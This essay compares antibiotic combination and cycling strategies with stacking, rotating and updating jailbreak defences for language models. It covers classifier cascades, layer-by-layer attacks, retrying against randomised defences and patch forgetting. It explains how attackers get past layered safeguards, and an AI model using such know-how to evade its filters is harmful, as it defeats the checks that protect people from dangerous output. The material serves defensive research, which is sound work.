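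Each drug also has to be strong enough to help prevent resistance to the others. In a follow-up to the British trial, streptomycin resistance appeared in 41% of patients who took 5 grams of PAS a day, but only 7% of those who took 20 grams. The lower dose was enough to treat the disease, but it did much less to prevent streptomycin resistance.

### When a second antibiotic adds little

Combinations have been less successful against sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often start with a beta-lactam, the class that includes penicillin, and some add an aminoglycoside because the two kill bacteria faster together in the laboratory. *Aminoglycosides for the Treatment of Severe Infection Due to Resistant Gram-Negative Pathogens* cites a 2014 review of trials that found no benefit from adding one, and more kidney damage. *Efficacy of Combination Therapies* describes an analysis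 of 47 trials in patients with a fever and very few white blood cells. Adding an aminoglycoside did not significantly change the number of deaths, although treatment succeeded more often in the patients with the fewest white cells. Some evidence also suggests a benefit for sepsis patients whose predicted risk of death is above 25%.

Two large trials tested colistin, a last-resort antibiotic, with and without meropenem. In the AIDA trial, which had 406 patients, treatment had failed after 14 days for 79% of those on colistin alone and 73% of those on both drugs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Colistin Monotherapy versus Combination Therapy for Carbapenem-Resistant Organisms* (2023) describes the OVERCOME trial, which randomly assigned 464 patients to colistin with either meropenem or a placebo. The combination again did no better, according to *Colistin monotherapy more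 effective than combinations for treating drug resistant infections* (Kohli, 2022), a news report whose title overstates the result.

The bacteria in these trials resisted carbapenems, the class of antibiotic that includes meropenem. Doctors hoped that meropenem would still help because it often works with colistin in the laboratory. But *The Role of Colistin in the Era of New β-Lactam/β-Lactamase Inhibitor Combinations* reports that laboratory results did not predict which AIDA patients would benefit. Researchers tested the bacteria of 171 patients and found synergy between the two drugs in 73. Those 73 patients were not significantly less likely than the others to die or to have their treatment fail.

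The sepsis trials also had a different aim from the tuberculosis trials. Tuberculosis treatment lasts for months, which gives rare resistant bacteria time to multiply. A patient with sepsis needs a drug that works within hours, and if the first one does, a second adds little. An extra jailbreak defence likewise helps only if it stops attacks that the existing defences miss.

### Killing bacteria and slowing resistance

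Drug combinations that kill bacteria quickly do not necessarily slow the evolution of resistance. *Optimal Drug Synergy in Antimicrobial Treatments* (Torella, Chait and Kishony, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show that synergy between drugs clears the infection sooner, which leaves less time for resistant mutants to appear, but also gives any mutant that does appear a larger advantage.

Suppose, for example, that each of two drugs halves the growth rate of bacteria when used alone. If their effects multiply, bacteria exposed to both grow at 25% of the normal rate. If the drugs are synergistic, the rate might be only 5%. In either case, a mutant immune to one drug is slowed only by the other, so it grows at 50% of the normal rate. That is twice as fast as the other bacteria in the first case and ten times as fast in the second.

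Hegreness, Shoresh and colleagues (2008), in *Accelerated evolution of resistance in multidrug environments*, found this effect in laboratory experiments, where bacteria adapted faster to drug pairs with more synergy. But a larger experiment suggests that synergy is a poor guide to how fast resistance will evolve. Jahn, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Compatibility of Evolutionary Responses to Constituent Antibiotics Drive Resistance Evolution*, grew eight lineages of *E. coli* under each of 22 antibiotics and 33 pairs. Combinations limited resistance overall, but some pairs did so much better than others. This depended less on how the two drugs interacted than on whether bacteria could combine the changes that protected them against each drug.

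Sakenova and colleagues tested whether collateral sensitivity makes a drug combination more effective. They grew seven lineages of *E. coli* for seven days under each drug alone and under each of seven pairs: four with collateral sensitivity, two neutral and one with cross-resistance. Under mecillinam alone, six of the seven lineages became fully resistant, with a 256-fold rise in MIC. When the researchers paired mecillinam with nitrofurantoin or levofloxacin, resistance to mecillinam less than doubled on average. The nitrofurantoin result fits the mechanism Roemhild and Andersson describe, in which some mutations that protect against mecillinam make the bacterium more vulnerable to nitrofurantoin.

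Lineages exposed to both ceftazidime and ciprofloxacin, the cross-resistant pair, became more resistant to each drug than lineages exposed to only one. This is probably because the same mutations help against both drugs, so the combination favours them even more strongly.

Most lineages under the neutral pairs also became less resistant than those under single drugs, so a combination can work without collateral sensitivity as long as bacteria have no easy way to escape both drugs. Collateral sensitivity did not guarantee success either. Bacteria that became resistant to cefoxitin or levofloxacin were more sensitive to the other drug, but combining the two slowed resistance only to cefoxitin. The experiment included just one cross-resistant pair. It was also short, whereas the malaria parasites that evolved resistance to two compounds at once took about two months to do so.

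### How overlap decides what a stack is worth

Xu and colleagues tested five jailbreak defences one at a time and recommend that others test them in combination. Their results can show what a stack might achieve. On Llama 3 8B, their many-turn attack succeeded for 68% of requests. Llama Guard cut that success by 52%, Hidden State Guard by 46% and Circuit Breakers by 24%. If a developer used all three, the attack success rate would depend on how far their failures overlapped:

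| How the failures overlap | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defence stops every attack | The three cuts add up to more than 100% | 0% |
| The defences fail independently | 68% × 0.484 × 0.545 × 0.757 | 13.6% |
| The failures overlap completely | 68% × 0.484 | 32.9% |

In the bottom row, Hidden State Guard and Circuit Breakers stop only attacks that Llama Guard would also have stopped, so the three defences together stop no more attacks than Llama Guard alone. Out of 200 requests, the attack would succeed on about 66 with complete overlap, 27 with independent failures and none in the best case.

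The general rule is

a′ = a × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

where a is the original success rate and m₁ is the share of successful attacks that the first defence misses. The second share, m₂, counts only attacks that got past the first defence, and m₃ counts only those that got past both. A developer who multiplies miss rates from separate tests is assuming that each defence does as well on the attacks its predecessors missed as on attacks in general.

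A weak defence can therefore be a better addition than a strong one. Suppose a developer already uses Llama Guard, which brings the rate down to 32.9%. Adding Hidden State Guard would not lower the rate further if it caught only attacks that Llama Guard already stops. Circuit Breakers is only about half as effective by itself, but if it caught only attacks that Llama Guard misses, it would cut the rate to 16.4%.

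Circuit Breakers also makes the calculation less certain, because it retrains the model and so could create a weakness. The two guards can only block, so on a fixed set of prompts a stack of both can't do worse than the better of the two. This is what adding Llama Guard to Hidden State Guard would do on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Hidden State Guard alone | Both, with complete overlap | Both, if independent |
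|---|---|---|---|
| Many-turn conversation | 37.1% | 32.9% | 17.9% |
| Request in another language | 24.0% | 13.0% | 6.6% |
| Request refined by a second model | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Hidden State Guard alone stopped the other ten attacks completely. Llama Guard would help with requests in other languages even in the worst case, because it stops more of them than Hidden State Guard does. It would add nothing against requests refined by a second model, because it never stopped any. Stacking defences can therefore protect against more families of attack if the defences have different weaknesses. But an attacker who can choose any attack would use many-turn conversation, against which both guards are weak. The benefit of stacking against that attacker depends almost entirely on how much the two guards' failures overlap.

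Even unrelated filters are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Imagine that half of all attacks are easy, so that any filter misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that any filter misses 90%. Each filter misses 50% on average. Two filters together miss 1% of the easy attacks and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41%, rather than the 25% a tester would get by multiplying the two filters' averages.

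| Number of filters | Expected from the average | Actual share missed | Share missed if attackers use only hard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Two | 25% | 41% | 81% |
| Three | 12.5% | 36.5% | 73% |

The third filter removes 12.5 percentage points in theory but only 4.5 in practice. Once attackers learn which attacks are hard to detect, the whole stack stops little more than a quarter of their attempts. Attacks spread over many turns of conversation may be hard to detect for any filter that reads one message at a time.

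### Do similar defences miss the same attacks?

The best evidence on overlap between jailbreak defences comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the activations of the model it protects, with two separate classifier models, which read the text. They scored about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. To make the comparison fair, they set every classifier and every pair to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

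The probe almost matched the larger classifier, and pairing the two stopped more attacks than either did alone. Pairing the two classifiers took more compute but brought only a modest gain, probably because they tended to rate the same exchanges as suspicious, while the probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what they take as input.

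This evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared scores across all the attempts and did not count how often two classifiers missed the same attempt. They also chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they reported results, which slightly inflates every pair's results. This probably didn't matter much, since the probe and the larger classifier did almost as well with equal weights. The attacks were also a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to both classifiers in a pair might find prompts that fool both.

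A developer who stacks defences of one type might find that they fail together, even if they use different methods. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reaches a classifier. They designed small changes that could defeat one purifier, then tried the same altered images on eight others. Some of these blurred the image, one compressed it and others rebuilt it with a generative model. The attacks still succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

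The result doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. All the purifiers protected the same classifier, which may explain some of the success, although attacks designed against weak purifiers did not transfer well to the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues also left out defences that detect and block suspicious inputs, as most jailbreak filters do, and they don't expect such defences to share weaknesses in the same way.

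### Layered classifiers in use

Anthropic protects some of its models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on artificial examples based on a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. Human testers tried to find jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that worked on more than five of the questions, each time producing at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would.

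| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, relative to the first | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that follows the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and a classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

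A single classifier that took the whole exchange as input seems to have done better than the first system, which stacked two classifiers. Neither classifier in the stack could process the question and answer together, so adding a third with the same limitation would not have helped. The comparison is imperfect because the single classifier was also larger than the old answer classifier and protected a different Claude model.

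The counts are too small to rank the newer systems by vulnerability. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. The reduction in cost is much clearer, and the final system also refused far less traffic than the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its original classifiers.

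Testers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the main testing programme found some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The last two systems save money by running the expensive classifier only on exchanges that the first stage flags. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The first stage can be allowed to flag some harmless exchanges because it does not refuse them, but only sends them to the second stage.

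In this arrangement, called a cascade, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. An attack therefore succeeds if it gets past the first stage, whereas in a strict stack it would have to get past every defence. The early layered design that defended only the requests its classifier flagged had the same flaw. Anthropic reduces the risk by making the first stage sensitive. For the two-classifier version, it set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from its own earlier tests, but new kinds of attack could still evade it more often.

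OpenAI's systems also have two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage checks for a dangerous subject, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. A subject filter should be harder to bypass with persuasion or role-play, because the request is still about biology whatever reason the user gives. It would be less effective against text disguised to hide the subject.

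### When attackers deal with the layers separately

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that conventional attacks never beat a three-layer system, but an attack that dealt with each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks beat most of the published defences they tested.

The 71% figure is for an attacker who can see which layer blocked each failed attempt. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed would need about a billion attempts on average. An attacker who also knows which layer blocked it can solve the three problems one at a time, which takes about 3,000 attempts. Similarly, bacteria could become resistant to three drugs one at a time if doctors gave the drugs one after another.

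McKenzie and colleagues recommend that a system give the same kind of refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocks the request. This would help but would not be enough, because an attack they prepared on one system still succeeded 33% of the time on another that they could not observe. They also advise developers not to use publicly available models as filters, since attackers can practise on them, and to test the whole stack with attacks designed to get past several layers.

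The test system was arguably weaker than a commercial one. Its best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, with a short prompt containing a few examples. Commercial filters are probably larger and have had much more specialised training. But other conditions favoured the defence. The researchers let the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than users would accept, and the system did not have to show answers as it wrote them. The 71% is good evidence that a stack can look perfect against ordinary attacks and still be weak, but it is not an estimate for any commercial product.

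Anthropic's exchange classifier makes it harder for an attacker to get past each layer separately, because it judges the question and answer together. It also checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. A filter that checks only finished answers would have to delay them or risk showing harmful text before checking it.

Attacks that get past several layers can also make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that broke up and disguised the text to get past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. A defence that forces attackers to use more disguise may therefore reduce harm even when it fails to block them. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises weaken the answers much less than others,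 and attackers can keep looking for better ones.

To find out whether a new layer is worth adding, a developer can run every layer on every test attack, even after one has blocked it, and count the attacks that only the new layer stops. If the system stops at the first block, the developer learns which layer acted first but not which others would have caught the same attack. Attackers will adapt to the new layer, so the developer should repeat the count with attacks that target the full stack.

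### What stacking costs

Each extra layer adds computation, and some add a noticeable delay. Xu and colleagues measured these costs for their five defences:

| Defence | Extra delay | Extra memory | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0.2 seconds | None | None |
| Llama Guard | 0.8 seconds | 15.3 gigabytes | 636 |
| Reminder | 1.4 seconds | None | 87 |
| Hidden State Guard | 3.2 seconds | 5.9 gigabytes | 298 |
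| Aligner | 29.7 seconds | 5.9 gigabytes | 2,279 |

Running Llama Guard and then Hidden State Guard would add about four seconds. Both check the user's message, so they could run at the same time and add only about three. Aligner rewrites the model's answer, so it can only run afterwards and would add another 30 seconds. The exact times depend on the researchers' equipment, but the differences are large enough to influence which defences a developer can combine.

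A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it uses activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe therefore adds almost no computation, and it seems to miss different attacks from the separate classifiers. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than they did. A developer would probably also have to retrain the probe whenever the model changed, because it depends on that model's activations.

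Over-refusal can also build up, because a harmless request has to get past every layer. Three filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests will together block 0.3% if they all block different requests, and 0.1% if they all block the same ones. The developer wants filters that catch different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests. However, filters that differ enough to catch different attacks may also block different harmless requests.

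A stack is worth using only if it stops more attacks than the best single filter at the same rate of over-refusal. A single filter could also stop more attacks if it were allowed to block 0.3% of harmless requests. To keep the stack's total at 0.1%, each of the three filters might have to block as little as 0.03%, and would then miss more attacks than it did in separate tests.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the probe's score with the classifier's. When the probe sends an exchange to the second-stage classifier, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, and refuses if the result is too high. A low score from one can then outweigh a false alarm from the other. But averaging can also let through an attack that only one of them recognises, which could not happen if either could block on its own.

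## Does rotating or regularly updating defences help?

Rotating defences probably protects a model less well than stacking them, because an attacker can find a jailbreak that beats each defence and retry it until that defence is in use. Regular updates are more promising, but only if each new patch preserves the protection of earlier ones.

### Why doctors tried rotating antibiotics

A hospital ward can vary its antibiotics without giving any patient two at once. In cycling, doctors treat nearly everyone with drug A for some weeks or months, then switch to drug B, and later return to A. In mixing, they use both drugs over the same period but give them to different patients.

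Cycling should work if resistance slows a bacterium's growth. While the ward uses B, faster-growing bacteria would outcompete those that resist A, so A would work again when doctors returned to it. Collateral sensitivity would speed this up. If resistance to either drug makes bacteria unusually sensitive to the other, every switch kills the bacteria that had adapted to the previous drug. Imamovic and Sommer therefore wanted to use their map of collateral sensitivities to choose which drugs doctors should alternate.

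Almost a decade before that map, Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch (2004), in *Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance*, had argued that cycling was unlikely to slow either the evolution or the spread of resistance. Their mathematical model of a hospital predicted that mixing would do better, because bacteria would meet a different drug more often. Suppose that a strain spreads to a new patient every ten days, and that the ward switches drugs every 90 days. Under cycling, the strain passes through about nine patients before it meets a different drug. Under an even mixture of two drugs, half of all moves bring it to a patient on the other drug, so it meets a change about every 20 days. (These numbers are invented.)

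Slow cycling also lets bacteria that resist the current drug become common, and most prescriptions then fail, as *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* describes. Doctors prefer different drugs, as University of Washington's *Cycling antibiotics ineffective study shows* (2004) points out, so neighbouring patients often receive different ones even without a deliberate mixing policy.

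### Switching drugs within one patient

A doctor can also alternate drugs within a single patient, and much faster than a ward could. Aulin, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Design principles of collateral sensitivity-based dosing strategies*, simulated two-week treatments in which bacteria could become resistant to either drug or to both. They ran each scenario 500 times. In one set of simulations, the drug changed every day, and collateral sensitivity, where present, halved the MIC:

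| Which drug works better on bacteria that resist the other? | Chance of resistance at the end |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.4% |
| Only the drug that comes first | 11.5% |
| Only the drug that comes second | 0.4% |
| Both | 0% |

The order matters because bacteria that resist the starting drug multiply on day one. If they are unusually sensitive to the next drug, that drug kills them on day two, while they are still rare. Otherwise they keep multiplying, and some may also acquire resistance to the second drug. Collateral sensitivity in one direction is much more common than in both, so this result gives doctors more drug pairs to choose from, provided they start with the right drug.

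For most schedules, the benefit also disappeared once the average drug concentration rose above 1.5 times the MIC. Daily switching failed too when a few bacteria already resisted the starting drug.

*Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusions with a similar model. In its simulations, very fast switching never eliminated the bacteria, and treatment succeeded only with strong collateral sensitivity in both directions.

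The doses probably explain much of the disagreement. Aulin and colleagues simulated doses that killed non-resistant bacteria, while Molina-Hernández and colleagues mostly simulated doses that only halved their growth. Non-resistant bacteria survive both drugs at the lower dose, so the treatment can work only if bacteria resistant to the current drug first replace them and the switch to the other drug then kills the replacements. In one simulated population, 95 bacteria resisted the current drug and five resisted neither. The next switch had a 59% chance of eliminating them all, but adding one bacterium that resisted both drugs cut the chance to 34%.

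Exposure to one drug can also change how easily bacteria adapt to the next, whatever their initial sensitivity to it. In *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity* (2022), Brepoels, Appermans and colleagues grew five lineages of *Salmonella* for 66 days in rising doses of cefotaxime, and five more without it. They then exposed every lineage to five other antibiotics, each at 1.5 times that lineage's own minimum inhibitory concentration, to cancel out any cross-resistance or collateral sensitivity. They ran 50 repeats for each lineage and drug, for a total of 2,500 populations.

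The cefotaxime lineages were more likely than the others to adapt to ampicillin and tetracycline, but less likely to adapt to chloramphenicol, ciprofloxacin and kanamycin. However, they had started out more resistant to chloramphenicol and ciprofloxacin. A map that records only changes in MIC would therefore have made those two drugs look like poor choices to follow cefotaxime, despite the lower chance of further adaptation.

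### Cycling in laboratory and hospital wards

Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, simulated hospitals in the lab, where each "patient" was a small well of liquid that might contain *E. coli*. A robot moved bacteria between wells to imitate infection and replaced about a fifth of the patients each day. They tested each strategy in four hospitals of 94 patients each. To make resistance more likely, they used bacteria that mutated about 100 times as fast as usual. The two drugs attacked different parts of the cell.

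Giving every patient both drugs cleared all the infections over 40 days. Cycling, with a switch every two days, did about as well as mixing, and both were worse than the combination but better than either drug alone. The combination was still best when some new patients arrived with bacteria resistant to one drug. When some arrived with bacteria resistant to both, the combination lost its advantage, and double resistance spread under every strategy.

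In *The impact of treatment strategies on the epidemiological dynamics*, Muetter, Angst and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, repeated the comparison with resistance genes that bacteria can pass to each other on plasmids. Again, no strategy could contain double resistance that new patients brought in. Across 20,000 simulated sets of conditions, combining drugs was among the best strategies in 98% of those without incoming double resistance and 87% of those with it, while cycling and mixing were rarely the single best. Similarly, neither stacking nor rotating defences can stop a jailbreak that already gets past all of them.

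The largest trial in real wards was van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues' *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (2018), which covered eight intensive care units in five European countries. For nine months, each unit cycled, changing its preferred group of antibiotics every six weeks. For another nine months, it mixed, changing group with each new course of treatment. The researchers randomised which strategy came first and swabbed the patients present once a month for resistant bacteria. They found resistant bacteria in 168 of 745 patients under cycling (23%) and 184 of 853 under mixing (22%).

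Both figures were below the 28% recorded before the trial, but no unit kept to its usual practice throughout, so the fall may have had other causes. The three groups made up only about 42% of the antibiotics the units used. Patients stayed for an average of seven days, so most left before the next six-weekly switch. The groups are also chemically related, and the researchers chose them because all three suited the infections, not because of collateral sensitivity. The trial is therefore good evidence against ordinary ward cycling, but it barely tests cycling between drugs with collateral sensitivity.

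Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos and colleagues (2014) noted in *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals* that earlier clinical studies had often favoured cycling, contrary to the theory. The order in which hospitals tried the strategies may explain part of this disagreement. Whichever strategy came later tended to look better, perhaps because hospitals were improving their hygiene at the same time. According to *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization*, resistant bacteria were 27% less common under cycling in the nine studies where it came after the comparison period, but 50% more common in the one study where it came before mixing. Two randomised studies found no significant difference.

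A hospital ward's choice of antibiotics may matter more than when it switches between them. *The Ecology of Antibiotic Use in the ICU* describes two units that alternated cefepime with another type of antibiotic every four months. Resistant infections rose during the cefepime periods and returned to their earlier level during the others, and overall resistance had not changed after 16 months. *Effects of Antibiotic Cycling Policy on Incidence of Healthcare-Associated MRSA* reports that cases of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, rose during a hospital-wide cycling programme and fell again when the standard policy returned. Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing*, concluded that data from nearly four million patient-days were too variable to call either cycling or mixing a success.

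### Rotation works only if the old adaptation fades

Whether rotation works may depend on which drugs are rotated. Yoshida, Galiñanes Reyes and colleagues (2017), in *Time-programmable drug dosing allows the manipulation, suppression and reversal*, alternated pairs of antibiotics daily for 24 days. Every pair without polymyxin B left *E. coli* resistant to both drugs, while several pairs with it left the bacteria resistant to only one.

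In one study, alternating polymyxin B with chloramphenicol prevented chloramphenicol resistance, probably because resistant bacteria died out whenever polymyxin B returned. When the researchers alternated polymyxin B with kanamycin, bacteria quickly became resistant to kanamycin but not to polymyxin B. The researchers think that kanamycin resistance slowed growth and so delayed polymyxin B resistance, which they expect might have appeared in a longer experiment.

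Bacteria in hospitals usually seem able to resist two antibiotics at once. Beckley and Wright (2021), in *Identification of antibiotic pairs that evade concurrent resistance*, analysed 448,563 test results from 23 hospitals, covering 875 combinations of a species and two antibiotics. Resistance to both drugs tended to occur together in 465 combinations, while resistance to one tended to go with sensitivity to the other in only six. They also point out that bacteria often lose resistance much more slowly than they gain it, so an old drug may still not work when doctors return to it.

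Attackers have even less reason to lose an old adaptation, because they can save their old jailbreaks. If a developer retires a defence and later brings it back unchanged, the jailbreaks that used to get past it will probably work immediately. Attackers have to search for new ones only if the defence, or the model behind it, has changed enough to break the old ones.

### Drawing a defence at random

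A developer can also rotate defences from one request to the next. Suppose that a system has four defences and draws one at random for each request. An attacker has a jailbreak that always gets past one of them and never gets past the other three. A single attempt succeeds 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Using all four defences together would stop this jailbreak every time. Even picking one defence at random and keeping it would be safer against a persistent attacker, because the jailbreak would have a 25% chance of working and retrying would not raise it.

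The random draw and the fixed choice let through the same share of attempts when averaged over many attackers with different jailbreaks. But with a fixed choice, a quarter of the jailbreaks work every time and the rest never do, while a random draw eventually gives an answer to nearly every attacker who keeps trying. The random draw is therefore worse if one harmful answer is enough to do the damage.

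The result changes if failed attempts have consequences. If the system closes the attacker's account after the first blocked attempt, the chance of success falls from 94% to 25%. Real systems can't treat every block as proof of an attack, because they sometimes block harmless requests too. If each block leads to a closed account with probability q, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

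P = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75q)

This gives the attacker a 25% chance of success when q is 1, 40% when q is 0.5 and 77% when q is 0.1. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance goes back up to 94%, even when every blocked attempt closes an account. How much rotation helps therefore depends heavily on how well the developer detects attackers and keeps them out.

Whether rotation helps also depends on secrecy. If the developer changes the defence once a week in a fixed order, an attacker may be able to recognise the current one from its delays or the wording of its refusals. They would then wait at most three weeks for the defence they can beat, and would rarely risk a blocked attempt. Choosing a defence at random for every request prevents this, because knowing which defence handled the last message doesn't help the attacker predict which will handle the next.

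Choosing a defence at random also makes it harder to develop a new jailbreak, because when a revised prompt fails, the attacker can't easily tell whether the revision made it worse or a different defence checked it. But the extra work is limited. A prompt that gets past only one of four defences will succeed after four attempts on average, which an automated attack can easily make. If the four defences were stacked, the attacker would need a prompt that gets past all of them.

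Rotation does take less compute than a stack, because the system runs one defence per request instead of four. Its over-refusal rate is the average of the four defences' rates, whereas a stack's could be as high as their sum. An honest user whose question one defence wrongly refuses can also try again. A developer who can't afford a full stack might reasonably choose rotation, but should not expect it to stop someone who is willing to retry.

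### Moving-target defences for language models

In cybersecurity, a "moving-target defence" is a system that keeps changing so that attackers cannot prepare for it. Chen, Paliwal and Yan applied this idea to language models in *Jailbreaker in Jail* (2023). Their system collects answers from several models, filters out any that are unsafe or unresponsive, and chooses from the rest. On a set of adversarial questions, the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to zero. The filter may account for much of this drop, since it could remove unsafe answers even if the system never changed models.

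*FlexLLM* (2024) describes a defence that, at each request, changes the system prompt and the settings that control the model's word choice. The paper measures the defence's success against existing jailbreaks, which were not designed to beat a changing defence, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to it.

The simplest adaptive attack is to send the same prompt again. A rotating or regularly updated defence, like the random draw among four defences, might do well against single attempts but fail against repeated ones, so a fair test would allow many attempts.

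### Attackers and defenders that improve in turn

When a developer updates a defence instead of returning to an old one, attackers have no jailbreak that they already know will work. *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards* models a comparable change to antibiotic cycling, in which wards switch drugs when surveillance shows resistance instead of on a fixed calendar. A developer can likewise update a defence when new jailbreaks appear, as Peng and colleagues did by retraining a guard on imitations of each new attack.

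Other researchers have automated the whole process by training an attacker and a defender against each other. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. In Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA), an attacking model learns from a record of successful jailbreaks and writes new ones, which the defending model then trains on. MAGIC instead uses reinforcement learning to improve the attacker and the defender in turn.

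Qi and colleagues' attack system keeps a list of strategies. It collects some from public sources and creates others by combining and altering existing ones, but adds a strategy only if it works well enough on a test model. After a failed attempt, the system can add another strategy to the prompt. With 200 strategies and up to three steps, there are 200³, or eight million, possible sequences.

The defender is a separate guard model that screens prompts. In each round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, looking for versions that the guard misclassifies, and the guard then trains on the results. The disguised harmless requests make the guard less likely to treat every unusual format as an attack. The final guard detected 95% of harmful prompts on average across nine test sets, and let through nearly all the harmless requests in six ordinary test sets.

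A defender trained in this way can still be weak against a different attacker. The LSA paper reports that its final defender cut its own attacker's success rate to 7%. When Qi and colleagues ran their attack on the released LSA and MAGIC defenders, it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each one. Those defenders could not adapt to the new attack, but a released product can't adapt until its next update either. The same caution applies to Qi and colleagues' guard. It detected 95% of the prompts in fixed test sets, which is easier than stopping an attacker who keeps adjusting.

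Defences for AI agents can also update themselves without retraining the model. The main system in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* collects cases where an attack succeeded or the agent failed its task, identifies which part of the defence was responsible, and has a language model revise that part. On new test cases, four kinds of attack succeeded between 1.0% and 15.4% of the time, compared with 13% to 66% for handwritten defences. Attacks hidden in web pages, emails or other outside material had the lowest success rate, while attacks that planted false instructions in the agent's memory succeeded 6.7% of the time.

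Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, use a similar approach for ordinary jailbreaks. Their system starts with no rules. Whenever a judge decides that a jailbreak has worked, a language model writes a rule that describes the method, such as nested role-play, but leaves out the harmful topic so that the rule can help against the same method with other topics. Hu and Hooi also tested an attack that combined several methods to avoid triggering the rules, and report that the defence remained effective. Over-refusal did not increase as the list of rules grew.

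A defence that learns only from successful attacks has to fail before it can improve, and for the most dangerous requests, even one failure may be too many. Hu and Hooi count these early failures in their results, which makes their success rates more realistic.

### Do later patches undo earlier ones?

Training a neural network on something new can make it lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the open model Tulu 3, for example, later training stages undid much of the protection from the first stage. A jailbreak patch that involves retraining could similarly undo much of the protection from earlier patches, though the Tulu 3 stages were not themselves jailbreak patches.

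Suppose that a developer releases three patches in turn. Each cuts the success rate of its target to 10%, but also undoes half of the protection that remains against earlier targets. (These numbers are invented.)

| Family | No patches | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised strings | 60% | 10% | 35% | 48% |
| Disguised text | 60% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
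| Many-turn conversation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% |

After all three patches, attacks that use machine-optimised strings still succeed 48% of the time. A developer who tests each patch only against the attack it targets would see every patch succeed and miss this. No attack's success rate has risen above 60%, so the patches have not created a weakness, but they now give much less protection than they once did.

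The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old attacks into the training for each new patch. Howe and colleagues did this in each round of their training against machine-optimised strings. Qi and colleagues keep old strategies in the attacker's list, so the attacker can use them in later rounds to write new prompts against the current guard. This is probably better than reusing the old prompts word for word, because a guard could learn to recognise those without resisting the method behind them. Qi and colleagues also start each round from the previous version of the guard to preserve its robustness, although that alone does not prevent forgetting.

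Qi and colleagues warn that further training may also make the attacker forget methods that used to work, because LSA and MAGIC store most of its skill in a model's parameters. The defender would then no longer train against those methods and could lose its resistance to them without this showing in either model's scores. Human attackers would discover the weakness first because they keep their old prompts.

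Defences outside the model avoid part of this problem. If a developer adds a new blocking filter and keeps the old ones, the system still blocks every prompt that it blocked before, though it uses more computation and may refuse more harmless requests. Written rules do not overwrite each other in the way that training can, but a useful rule may still be missing or inactive when it is needed. Hu and Hooi's system, for example, stores at most four rules for each type of attack and applies at most two to any request. The system in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* looks for the smallest change that fixes the latest failures. Small changes are less likely to break older protections, but this does not guarantee that earlier fixes still work.

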